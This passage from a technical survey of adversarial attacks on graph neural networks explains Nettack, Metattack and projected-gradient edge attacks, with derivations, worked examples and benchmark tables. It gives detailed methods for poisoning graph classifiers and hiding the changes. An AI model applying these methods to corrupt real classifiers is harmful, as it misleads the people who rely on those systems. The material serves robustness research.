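Trained weights can cancel the common part, as the subtraction on the path did, though random weights almost never do. The correlation with rank does not settle the cause either, because a network that fails to train for some other reason may also end up with low-rank features. *Laplacian-LoRA* and *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) both report gains from changing how propagation treats different frequencies, which suggests that better optimisation is not the whole answer.

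Kormann and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, that distant nodes carry little information about a node's class. This alone cannot explain the GCN's collapse, since a 64-layer GCNII draws on equally distant nodes and still scores 76.3% on Cora. It does explain why preventing the collapse improves accuracy so little. Between 2 and 64 layers, GCNII gains nothing on Cora and 0.3 points on Pubmed, and on Roman-Empire it peaks at four layers. Park and colleagues likewise found that shallow networks do better on many datasets even when deep ones train well, with Squirrel, Chameleon and the large citation network ogbn-arxiv among the exceptions.

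## Nettack: changing the label of one chosen node

Nettack, a method by Zügner and colleagues, makes a few changes to a graph so that a GCN mislabels one chosen node, the target. Someone might use it, for example, to have a paper on neural networks classified as theory. This is called a targeted attack, whereas other attacks try to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Nettack uses a simplified two-layer GCN with the ReLU removed. A year later, Wu and colleagues found that removing the ReLU barely lowers accuracy on citation networks.

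### A search with a training run inside it

Few attackers control a whole network, so Nettack confines the changes to a set of attacker nodes. The attacker may change only these nodes' features, and every added or deleted edge must have at least one end in the set. In a direct attack, the set contains only the target. In an influencer attack, the target lies outside the set, and the attacker must act through other nodes, usually the target's neighbours. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how a classifier rates another account. Adding or removing one word in a node's features counts the same towards the budget as changing one edge.

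Let v₀ be the target and c₀ its original class. The attacker looks for the changed graph (A′, X′) that maximises

max_(c≠c₀) ln Z*_(v₀c) − ln Z*_(v₀c₀),

where Z* holds the class probabilities from a GCN whose weights minimise the training loss on (A′, X′). The problem has two levels because every candidate graph leads to a different trained model. This is the poisoning version. The evasion version is simpler because the weights are fixed.

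An exact search is impractical because the model must be retrained to test each change. On Cora-ML, a direct attack could begin by changing any of 2,809 possible edges at the target or any of 2,879 words in its features, so testing only the first change would take 5,688 training runs. An edge is either present or absent, so the attack cannot follow a gradient in small steps, as attacks on image classifiers do.

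### The linearised GCN as surrogate

Zügner and colleagues avoid the training runs by attacking a surrogate, the linearised GCN softmax(Â²XW). They train it once on the clean graph and then hold W fixed while they change edges and words. They also drop the softmax, which shifts the logarithms of all class probabilities at a node by the same amount and so leaves their differences unchanged. What remains is the surrogate loss:

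L_s = max_(c≠c₀) [Â²XW]_(v₀c) − [Â²XW]_(v₀c₀)

This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the surrogate mislabels the target. The matrix XW gives each node one score per class, based only on its own words. Row v₀ of Â² sets the weight of each node's scores in the target's prediction. Changing an edge alters that row, and changing a word alters XW.

The surrogate leaves out the ReLU and the effect of retraining, so only an experiment can show whether changes that make it misclassify the chosen node also make a real GCN trained on the corrupted graph misclassify it.

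### One change at a time

Even this simpler problem has too many combinations of changes to search in full, so Nettack is greedy. At each step, it computes the surrogate loss that each permitted edge or word change would produce and makes the change with the highest loss, until it has used up the budget. It never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss two changes that work only in combination.

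A small example shows how inserted edges flip a label. Suppose there are two classes, and let each node's score be its score for the target's true class minus its score for the other class. The target and its only neighbour both score +1. The attacker can connect the target to otherwise isolated nodes that score −1. Before the attack, every entry of Â² for the target and its neighbour is 1/2, so the target's margin is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

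After k insertions, the target's degree plus one is k + 2, while the same quantity is 2 for the neighbour and for each inserted node. Squaring Â gives the target's own score a weight of

1/(k + 2)² + (k + 1)/(2(k + 2)),

and gives the neighbour and each inserted node a weight of

(1/(k + 2) + 1/2)/√(2(k + 2)).

| Insertions | Weight of the target's own score | Weight of the neighbour and of each inserted node | Margin |
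|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4444 | 0.3402 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.2652 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.4400 | 0.2214 | −0.003 |

The first inserted node cancels the existing neighbour's influence, and the next two outweigh the target's own words. Those words lose little weight as nodes are added, because the first multiplication passes them to every new neighbour and the second passes part of them back. Deleting the existing edge would not help the attack, because an isolated target keeps a margin of 1.

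In their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues allow a budget equal to the target's degree plus two, which is exactly the three insertions needed here. If the target had ten such neighbours, the attacker would need 17 insertions, five more than the budget. However, a real graph usually has better candidates than isolated nodes. In the original example, connecting the target to a node that already has one neighbour, also scoring −1, lowers the margin to 0.371 in a single step.

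An influencer attack is much harder here. If the attacker can only join isolated nodes to the neighbour, each inserted node is two steps from the target. The margin falls to 0.590, 0.390 and 0.271 after the first three insertions and becomes negative only after the tenth.

Word changes are simpler to score because the surrogate is linear in X. Adding a word at node u changes the target's margin by the entry for u in row v₀ of Â², multiplied by the difference between the word's weights for the two classes. At the start of the example, adding a word at the neighbour changes the margin as much as adding the same word at the target.

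### Scoring every edge exactly

To choose the best edge, Nettack needs row v₀ of Â² after each possible change. Recomputing the matrix thousands of times would be slow, but each entry has a simple form. For two different nodes u and v,

[Â²]_uv = (1/√(d̃_u d̃_v)) × (A_uv/d̃_u + A_uv/d̃_v + Σ_k 1/d̃_k),

where d̃ is a node's degree plus one and the sum runs over the common neighbours k of u and v. Adding or deleting an edge between m and n changes only the degrees of m and n, and only the two-step paths that use that edge. Zügner and colleagues therefore derived a formula that corrects the affected terms of each entry in constant time, whatever the size of the graph.

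Only nodes within two steps of the target have non-zero entries in the target's row. If the graph has N nodes, t of them in that neighbourhood, and there are D words, the time for one greedy step grows in proportion to N × t + D per attacker node. The factor N remains because any node could become a new neighbour.

The exact scores give Nettack an advantage over methods that rank edges by gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an entry of A, but the attacker has to flip the entry between 0 and 1. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss, the gradients were often poor approximations and sometimes had the wrong sign.

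### Limits meant to hide the changes

An attack on an image can go unnoticed by changing each pixel slightly, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent. To keep their changes hard to notice, Zügner and colleagues therefore require the corrupted graph to preserve two statistics of the original.

The first is the degree distribution. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α). Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the changed graph and for both together, leaving out nodes below a minimum degree. A likelihood-ratio test then measures how much better two separate power laws fit the degrees than a single one. Statisticians usually report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, but Nettack accepts a change only if the p-value is above 0.95, which means a test statistic below about 0.004. Two sets of degrees drawn from the same power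 law would fail this test 95% of the time.

The published formula for the log-likelihood adds the term (α + 1) Σ log d_i, although a power law requires subtracting it. If the software follows the formula, 0.004 is a working threshold with no exact statistical meaning.

Nettack uses co-occurrence to limit changes to a node's words. It can always remove a word, but it can add one only if that word has appeared elsewhere with enough of the node's existing words, and rare existing words count for more than common ones. Suppose a paper contains two words, one that co-occurs with 10 others and one that co-occurs with 1,000. A candidate that has appeared with only the first word scores (1/10)/2 = 0.05, and one that has appeared with only the second scores (1/1,000)/2 = 0.0005. The threshold is half the highest possible score, or about 0.025, so only the first candidate passes.

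The limit on words affects which words Nettack changes. In Cora-ML papers about neural networks, its most frequent word changes involved "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without the limit, they included "david", which appears in no paper of that class. Nettack still succeeded with both limits in place.

The degree test does little to protect the target, because it examines the whole graph at once. In the worked example, the target's degree rises from one to four, which anyone inspecting that node would notice, but the degree distribution over thousands of nodes would barely change. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, argue that adding or deleting even a few edges can noticeably alter the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and they propose moving existing edges instead.

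### The 2018 results

Zügner and colleagues drew five random splits of each dataset and attacked 40 test nodes per split, or 200 per dataset. The surrogate had classified all of these nodes correctly. In each split, ten targets had the highest margins, ten had the lowest, and 20 were chosen at random. The budget for a target of degree d was d + 2 changes. After each attack, they trained the victim model on the corrupted graph and checked the label it predicted for the target.

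The study tested Nettack on the GCN, Column Networks (another type of neural network for linked data) and DeepWalk, which uses only the edges. It compared Nettack with a gradient attack and a random attack that joins the target to nodes of other classes. In the influencer attack, Nettack controlled five of the target's neighbours. The table gives the fraction of targets that each model still classified correctly.

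| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, Column Network | Cora-ML, DeepWalk | Citeseer, GCN | PolBlogs, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, through neighbours | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

On the clean graph, the GCN scores 0.90 instead of 1 because the surrogate determined which nodes counted as correctly classified. After a direct attack, the GCN classified only 1% of the Cora-ML targets correctly, so the missing ReLU and the fixed weights evidently did little to weaken the attack. On the surrogate, about three changes were enough on average. Changing edges had more effect than changing words, and doing both worked best.

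DeepWalk does not use Â, yet it did almost as badly as the GCN, so the inserted edges must damage the information in the graph itself, not just exploit a peculiarity of the GCN's propagation rule. The original label may also no longer be correct. With d + 2 insertions, most of a target's neighbours can belong to another class, and a person who saw only the citations might relabel the paper too.

The number of wrong edges only partly explains Nettack's success, because the GCN still classified 61% of the Cora-ML targets correctly after a random attack with the same budget. Random edges probably connect the target to nodes from several classes, so no single wrong class outweighs the correct one, whereas Nettack can choose nodes that all shift the prediction towards the same wrong class. On PolBlogs, which has only two classes, random edges did more damage than the gradient attack.

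The influencer attacks were much weaker, as the worked example suggests. Oddly, DeepWalk classified 91% of the targets correctly on PolBlogs after an influencer attack, up from 63% on the clean graph. Zügner and colleagues do not explain the increase.

They also grouped the targets by degree:

| Degree of target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean graph | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
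| Correct after Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

The Nettack paper concludes that high-degree nodes are only slightly harder to attack. But the budget grows with the degree, so a target with 100 edges received 102 changes. The table therefore doesn't show how well high-degree nodes resist a fixed number of changes.

Attackers may not know the whole graph, so another test gave Nettack only part of it, both for training the surrogate and for choosing the changes. A direct attack was still effective with 10% of the nodes. An influencer attack needed 75% of the nodes, as well as more changes. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the known part always grew outwards from the target. On Cora-ML, 10% is 281 nodes, which probably includes every node within two steps of a typical target.

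### A concurrent attack that deletes one edge

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, developed a different kind of attack at the same time. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that tries out changes to the graph and receives a reward of 1 if the classifier's label becomes wrong and −1 if it stays right. The program picks an edge by choosing one end and then the other, which keeps the number of options manageable. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not its weights or a surrogate.

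In a test on citation networks, the program could delete a single edge within two steps of each target, and the GCN was not retrained. Accuracy on 1,000 Cora papers fell from 81.0% to 71.2%. Deleting random edges lowered it to 78.5%, and an exhaustive search found that no permitted deletion could lower it below 70.7%. A gradient attack was almost as strong, lowering accuracy to 71.3%, but it had full access to the model, while the reinforcement learning attack needs less information. The trained program also lowered accuracy on 500 other papers from 80.2% to 75.0% without querying the classifier about them.

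The drop of about ten points is small compared with Nettack's results, but Nettack could also insert edges and make at least three changes for any connected target. Dai and colleagues deliberately allowed only one deletion. They warned that, because papers in these datasets have few edges, an attacker who changes too many may alter a node's true label instead of fooling the classifier. That objection applies more strongly to Nettack's budget of d + 2 changes.

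### The 2026 benchmark

Nettack's method of choosing 40 targets became a standard in later studies of targeted attacks. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, argued that this method makes attacks look more effective than they are, because the targets are chosen without regard to degree and small citation graphs contain few high-degree nodes. They re-evaluated six published attacks in over 453,000 training runs, about 354,500 of which were for tuning the surrogates, victims and defended models. Each round had 50 targets that the victim classified correctly: the ten highest and ten lowest by degree, the ten highest and ten lowest by margin, and ten chosen at random. Each attack could change a fixed number of edges, from one to five.

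They also added a simple baseline that needs no surrogate. For each change, it randomly chooses either to add an edge to the best-connected node in a random sample or to delete the edge to the neighbour whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. The baseline does not take classes into account, so some of its new edges lead to nodes that support the correct label.

With one change per target on Cora, Nettack caused the GCN to mislabel 29.6% of the targets in evasion attacks and 33.5% in poisoning attacks. The baseline caused it to mislabel 13.2% and 15.5%, respectively.

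These figures are not directly comparable with the far stronger 2018 result, a 99% error rate, because the experiments differed. In 2018, a paper with four citations received six changes, compared with only one here. The benchmark used Cora instead of Cora-ML, and its main tests changed edges but not words. It also attacked only nodes that the victim model had classified correctly, so the error rate before the attack was zero, whereas the 2018 GCN mislabelled 10% of its targets on the clean graph. The benchmark also defined GCN more broadly, since tuning could give the network up to four layers and replace the sum over neighbours with a mean or a maximum.

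Ngo and colleagues measured the effects of two of their own choices: adding degree to the selection of targets and tuning the victim model. For Nettack against the GCN on Cora with a budget of one change, adding degree lowered the error rate by about seven points in both evasion and poisoning. Tuning raised it by 0.3 points in evasion and 1.5 in poisoning. The smaller budget is therefore probably the main reason their results differ from those of 2018. Tuning mattered much more in other cases, such as one attack on the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), where it changed the error rate by an average of 15 points.

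Larger budgets do more damage, but each increase adds less. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets mislabelled after poisoning. PNA is a network that combines several ways of summarising a node's neighbours.

| Attack and victim | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, GCN | 33.5 | 51.9 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| Nettack, GIN | 34.1 | 55.1 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| Nettack, GraphSAGE | 27.1 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
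| Nettack, PNA | 35.6 | 59.6 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Baseline, GCN | 15.5 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Baseline, PNA | 37.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

With five changes, the GCN resisted better than the other three networks on Cora, although Nettack designs its changes on a simplified GCN. But averaged over Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed and all five budgets, the error rate under Nettack was lowest for GraphSAGE, at 48.0%, and between 53.4% and 57.4% for the other three, including the GCN. When only one change was allowed, the baseline was more effective than Nettack against PNA.

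Nettack was usually more effective in poisoning than in evasion. Retraining alone may explain part of the difference, because the targets include the ten correctly classified nodes with the lowest margins, and a newly trained network might mislabel some of these even on a clean graph.

Many of the surviving targets are probably well connected. Ngo and colleagues averaged the evasion results of Nettack and two other attacks over the four victims and found that 88% of Cora targets with one edge were mislabelled, compared with 61% of those with five edges and 6% of those with 14, although the share did not fall steadily in between. The worked example shows why. If the target has ten neighbours that score +1 and no other edges, its margin starts at 1.72, and five insertions lower it only to 0.97. The 2018 results by degree don't show this resistance because well-connected targets were given much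 larger budgets.

In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues fairly criticise the original study for giving no standard deviations and for choosing none of its targets for their high degree. But they also state that Zügner and colleagues evaluated Nettack on only one victim model, the GCN. The study reported results for three, which Ngo and colleagues list correctly in their own overview of the attacks.

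In the benchmark, Nettack remained the strongest attack overall on the three citation networks. However, PR-BCD, which follows gradients within randomly chosen blocks of the adjacency matrix, did better against the GCN in evasion at every budget on Cora and Citeseer. Defences can remove most of Nettack's effect. With GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes, one change on Cora caused errors on only 6.8% of targets in evasion and 7.5% in poisoning.

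Nettack failed almost completely on two graphs with low homophily, Squirrel and Chameleon. In the evasion setting on Squirrel, it made the GCN mislabel 1.9% of targets with one change and 2.1% with five. The baseline reached 24.9% with one change and 71.5% with five, and PR-BCD reached 69.9% and 73.1%. Low homophily cannot be the whole explanation, because these other attacks succeeded on the same graph. PR-BCD also uses a GCN as its surrogate, so the cause may be Nettack's linearisation or its degree test, but the benchmark has no experiment that separates the two. The benchmark uses the original versions of both graphs, which contain duplicate nodes.

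Nettack is also slow, because it considers every node as a possible new neighbour. Choosing one edge for each of 50 targets took 20 seconds on Cora and seven minutes on Pubmed. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, a single target took about 21 minutes, and Ngo and colleagues could not finish the full set of tests within their 120-hour limit. An attack called SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around the target, needed about half a second once its surrogate was ready. On ogbn-arxiv, it made the GCN mislabel 36.7% of the targets with one change and 58.7% with five.

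## Metattack and projected gradient descent: lowering accuracy across the graph

Nettack attacks one target node at a time. Zügner and Günnemann tried it on whole graphs, picking a new random target for every change, but it finished within three days only on Citeseer, the sparsest of their three datasets. Their own method, now usually called Metattack, raises the error rate over all unlabelled nodes with one shared budget of changes. It is a poisoning attack and, unlike Nettack, accounts for the victim model's retraining when choosing each change.

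### The graph as a setting to optimise

As in Nettack's poisoning problem, each candidate graph leads to different trained weights θ, and the attacker looks for the graph whose weights perform worst. A learning rate also affects the final loss only through the trained model, and one way to tune it is to differentiate that loss with respect to it, through every training step. Zügner and Günnemann do this with the adjacency matrix, and use the resulting gradient, which they call a meta-gradient, to increase the loss instead of reducing it.

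A single training step is enough to show how it works. Let g(θ, A) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, α the learning rate, and ℓ(θ, A) the loss that the attacker wants to raise. Training moves the weights from θ₀ to

θ₁ = θ₀ − α g(θ₀, A),

so θ₁ depends on A. The effect of a small change in the entry A_uv is therefore

dℓ/dA_uv = ∂ℓ/∂A_uv − α (∂ℓ/∂θ₁) · (∂g/∂A_uv).

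The first term is the direct effect with the weights held fixed, which is all that an evasion attack needs. The second is the effect through training. With more steps, each one adds its own correction,

dθ_(t+1)/dA_uv = dθ_t/dA_uv − α dg(θ_t, A)/dA_uv,

where the last derivative includes the dependence of θ_t itself on A.

Suppose every paper has one feature, +1 or −1, and the classifier has one weight θ. Let m_i be paper i's feature after two multiplications by Â. Paper i's score is θm_i, and a positive score means class 1. Training starts from θ₀ = 0 and uses one labelled paper p, which belongs to class 1. The loss ln(1 + exp(−θm_p)) has gradient −m_p/2 at θ₀, so one step with α = 2 gives θ₁ = m_p. Any other paper q then has the score m_p m_q. An attacker can lower that score by changing edges near q, which alters m_q, or edges near p, which alters m_p.

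Let p and q be in separate parts of the graph, each with one neighbour, and let all four papers have the feature +1. Then m_p = m_q = 1, and q's score is 1. If the attacker joins p to three isolated papers with the feature −1, m_p falls to −0.003, by the same arithmetic as in the Nettack example. The trained weight θ and q's score both become −0.003, so q is misclassified even though no edges changed in its part of the graph. An attack that held θ fixed at 1 would not change p's edges to harm q, because q's score would stay at 1.

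Metattack applies this to the linearised GCN, with 100 training steps instead of one. Since edges can't change in small steps, the attacker uses the gradient only to rank the possible changes:

score(u, v) = (1 − 2A_uv) × dℓ/dA_uv

The factor in front is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score marks a promising insertion or deletion. Metattack adds or removes the edge between the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate on the changed graph from new random starting weights, and computes a new gradient. The 399 changes allowed on Cora-ML take 399 training runs, but each run gives scores for all 3.9 million pairs of papers at once. Like other gradient scores, these are less exact than Nettack's.

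Every change must pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution, and no node may lose its last edge. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped the degree test on Citeseer, the attack became hardly any stronger.

### Guessed labels and cheaper gradients

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels, so ℓ has to be a substitute for the loss on those nodes. One option, Meta-Train, raises the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model with a high training error will probably generalise badly too. This can fail, because a model that overfits has a low training loss and still makes many errors on other nodes. The other option, Meta-Self, first trains the surrogate on the clean graph, takes its predictions as the labels of the unlabelled nodes, and raises the loss on those. The attacker uses these predicted labels only in ℓ and still trains the surrogate on the known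 labels alone.

Computing the full meta-gradient takes a lot of memory and computation. The attacker has to store the weights from every training step and, since g is already a gradient, compute second derivatives. The simplest approximation treats the final weights as constants, so it leaves out the entire effect that changing an edge has on the loss through training. A better one adds up the gradients of the loss at all the training steps, holding the weights constant at each. It needs no second derivatives or stored weights. It still leaves out how changing an edge would have altered the weights, but it favours edges that raise the loss throughout training, not only at the end.

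The table gives the GCN's error rate in percent after changes to 5% of the edges. DICE, a simple baseline, deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between classes, using the true labels of all nodes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Final weights held constant | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Summed gradients, known labels | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
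| Summed gradients, known and guessed labels | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-gradient, known labels (Meta-Train) | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-gradient, guessed labels (Meta-Self) | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient, true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

If the attack ignores how its changes to the graph affect training, it does almost nothing and is weaker than DICE on all three graphs. Using the summed gradients restores much of its strength on Cora-ML but is less reliable on the other graphs. Having to guess the labels weakens the attack little. Using the true labels made it stronger only on PolBlogs and made it weaker on Cora-ML, which Zügner and Günnemann don't explain.

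### The damage from changing 5% of the edges

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the number of errors by nearly half, adding about 200 mislabelled papers among some 2,500 unlabelled ones. Each additional error took two edge changes, compared with almost five on the denser PolBlogs. On Citeseer, fewer than 200 changes made the GCN perform worse than a logistic regression that uses only the papers' words and ignores citations.

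Changing 1% of the edges raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.0%, within the margin of uncertainty, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. With 5% changed, the GCN still labelled three-quarters of the papers correctly, so at that budget Zügner and Günnemann exaggerate when they write in their introduction that the attacks can make a model "near-useless" in production.

Metattack's changes also harmed other models, though unevenly. On Cora-ML, Column Networks lost 3.0 points of accuracy, compared with 7.9 for the GCN. DeepWalk's error rate on PolBlogs rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than random guessing between two classes. Its error rate on Citeseer did not change, and Nettack and DICE both did more harm there.

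The attack did less damage when Zügner and Günnemann limited the attacker's view to 30% of the nodes, grown outwards from the labelled ones, even though they doubled the budget to 10%. The GCN's error rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer it was 28.7%, practically the same as on the clean graph. Allowing changes to words as well as edges didn't strengthen the attack. On Citeseer with a budget of 10%, the error was 37.2% with both kinds of change and 38.6% with edge changes alone, probably because changing a word uses as much of the budget as changing an edge and usually has less effect.

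Insertions make up about four-fifths of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted edges | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Inserted edges | 9.4% | 71.4% |

This is to be expected on a homophilous graph. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, add that an edge between classes does most harm when both nodes have few neighbours, because Â then gives it a large weight. But joining different classes doesn't fully explain the harm. DICE uses about half its budget on such edges, roughly 200 on Cora-ML compared with Metattack's 285, yet adds only 1.4 points to the error rate. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's inserted edges with ordinary ones by degree, distance between the two nodes and number of shortest paths through the edge. They found only a slight preference for distant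 nodes with low degrees, and did not establish what makes the edges so harmful.

### Damage through the weights

They found part of the answer by swapping weights between graphs. They trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then ran each set of weights on both graphs. The table gives the accuracy.

| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
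|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The attack works mainly by making training go wrong. Changing nearly 2,000 edges lowers accuracy by two points if the weights are clean, while poisoned weights lower it by 33 points even on the untouched graph. Similarly, in the example with papers p and q, q keeps its correct label on the poisoned graph if the weight is still 1, but gets the wrong one on the clean graph if the weight is −0.003.

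If so, the changes should cluster around the labelled nodes, because only those are in the training loss. Yoon, In and colleagues counted the changes on Citeseer in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024), with 10% of the nodes labelled and 5% of the edges changed. On average, 182 of Metattack's 182.5 changes involved a labelled node, although fewer than one in five pairs of nodes include one. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports a more extreme version of this pattern. When Metattack changes 20% of the edges overall, it makes more changes among the training nodes than there were edges between them originally.

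Yoon and colleagues traced the clustering to the second term of the meta-gradient, which captures the effect of a change through training. This term was far larger for pairs with a labelled node, while the first term, for the direct effect, was about equally large for all pairs. When they fixed the surrogate's weights, the changes spread out over the graph, but the attack became much weaker. They still saw the clustering as a limitation, because Metattack almost never considers an edge between two unlabelled nodes. Their own attack, Metacon, adds a loss on the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training, so that edges among these nodes affect the training too. The loss is lower when the surrogate makes similar predictions for a node in the original graph and in a slightly altered copy, and different predictions for different nodes.

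### Projected gradient descent on edges

A GCN trained on clean data is still vulnerable to later changes to its graph. The weight swap doesn't show otherwise, because Metattack's edges were chosen for their effect on training. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked a GCN with fixed weights and did far more damage with the same number of edges.

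They also replaced the greedy search. Their attack assigns every pair of nodes a variable s, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise, and then lets s take any value from 0 to 1. A pair with s = 0.3 and no edge enters the adjacency matrix as an edge of weight 0.3. The loss now changes smoothly with s, so the attacker can improve all the variables together by gradient descent:

s ← Π(s − ηĝ)

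Here ĝ is the gradient of the attack loss, which is low when the GCN makes many errors, and η is the step size. The projection Π returns the nearest point within the budget. It clips every value to between 0 and 1. If the clipped values would add up to more than the budget, it first subtracts the same number μ from every value, with μ chosen so that the clipped values add up exactly to the budget. For example, with a budget of one flip, the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 give a μ of 0.3 and become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.

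After 200 such steps, the attack treats the values as probabilities and draws 20 random sets of flips. In the example, a draw has a 0.24 probability of flipping both remaining pairs, which exceeds the budget, and the same probability of flipping neither. The attack keeps the most harmful draw that stays within the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD can lower the probability of a pair that looked promising early on, whereas Metattack keeps each flip it selects.

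The results below are error rates on 1,000 test papers, with 5% of the edges changed and the GCN's weights fixed. CE and CW are two versions of the attack loss. CE is negative cross-entropy, and CW is the classification margin with a floor, below which lowering a node's margin further doesn't change the loss. The greedy attack is Metattack without retraining.

| Attack on a fixed GCN | Cora | Citeseer |
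|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD with CE loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD with CW loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

Metattack is the weakest of the gradient methods here, as expected from the weight swap. It still raised the misclassification rate on Cora by 4.5 points. On Cora-ML, it lowered the accuracy of a GCN with clean weights by only two points, even though the relative budget was five times as large. How much of its damage comes through training evidently varies with the dataset and the number of labels, and Xu and colleagues used only 140 labels on Cora.

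In the poisoning setting the ranking reverses. When Yoon and colleagues retrained the GCN on graphs changed by each attack, PGD with the CE loss had no measurable effect on Cora, where it had been the strongest attack on the fixed model. Xu and colleagues had proposed a variant for this setting that alternates between steps on the weights and steps on the edges. It gave error rates of 30.8% on Cora and up to 39.6% on Citeseer, close to Metattack's 29.6% and 39.7% in the same test. They cautioned that the variant's weights may be poorly trained, which would itself raise the error rate. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) supports this caution, describing alternating optimisation as weaker than reusing the edges from an evasion attack. For poisoning, it recommends computing gradients through training, which can also be done with PGD.

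### Changes spent on nodes that are already wrong

Metattack and the first version of PGD both use cross-entropy, the GCN's own training loss, which suits an attacker badly. For a node with probability p for its true class, the loss is −ln p, and its slope has size 1/p. A node at p = 0.1 therefore gets four times as much weight as one at p = 0.4 when the attack chooses which edges to change, even though with seven classes a node at 0.1 is certainly misclassified already. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that attacks on large graphs raised the loss while accuracy stayed the same.

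The CW loss ignores nodes that are clearly wrong, but it gives a confidently correct node as much weight as one near the boundary between two classes. In the worst case, the attack spends its whole budget on confident nodes without changing a single label. Geisler and colleagues instead maximise

tanh(highest score of a wrong class − score of the true class).

The slope of tanh is 1 where the two scores are equal and about 0.07 where they differ by 2, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose predicted class can be changed by altering a few edges. The greedy attacks use cross-entropy computed only on nodes that are still classified correctly. On Pubmed, this restriction doubled the loss of accuracy from a greedy attack. It hardly helped PGD, possibly because a node that has just become misclassified drops out of the gradient, loses its edge changes at the next projection and is classified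 correctly again.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, made a similar correction to Metattack's loss. Their attack, GraD, lowers p instead of ln p, which removes the factor 1/p from the gradient. They report that changing 5% of the edges gives error rates of 44.2% on Citeseer and 25.0% on Cora-ML, compared with 39.6% and 23.8% for Metattack.

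Yoon and colleagues' comparison allows a check on these gains. It gives the following error rates for a retrained GCN, again with 5% of the edges changed:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 26.1 | 14.7 | 5.0 |
| PGD with CE loss | 16.3 | 26.7 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| PGD with CW loss | 19.4 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| Metattack | 23.1 | 34.1 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
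| GraD | 23.2 | 33.6 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Metacon, faster version | 24.7 | 36.1 | 24.3 | 24.8 |

Most of GraD's advantage disappears in Yoon and colleagues' tests. They used the largest components of the graphs, while Liu and colleagues' main tests used the full graphs, which may account for part of the difference. Metacon's lead over Metattack is also modest, at 0.7 to 2.0 points, and was reported by Metacon's designers, who tuned its settings. Metattack's results have been similar across studies. The error rate it caused on Cora-ML was 24.5% in the original study and 23.8% and 23.6% in the two later ones.

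### Graphs with millions of nodes

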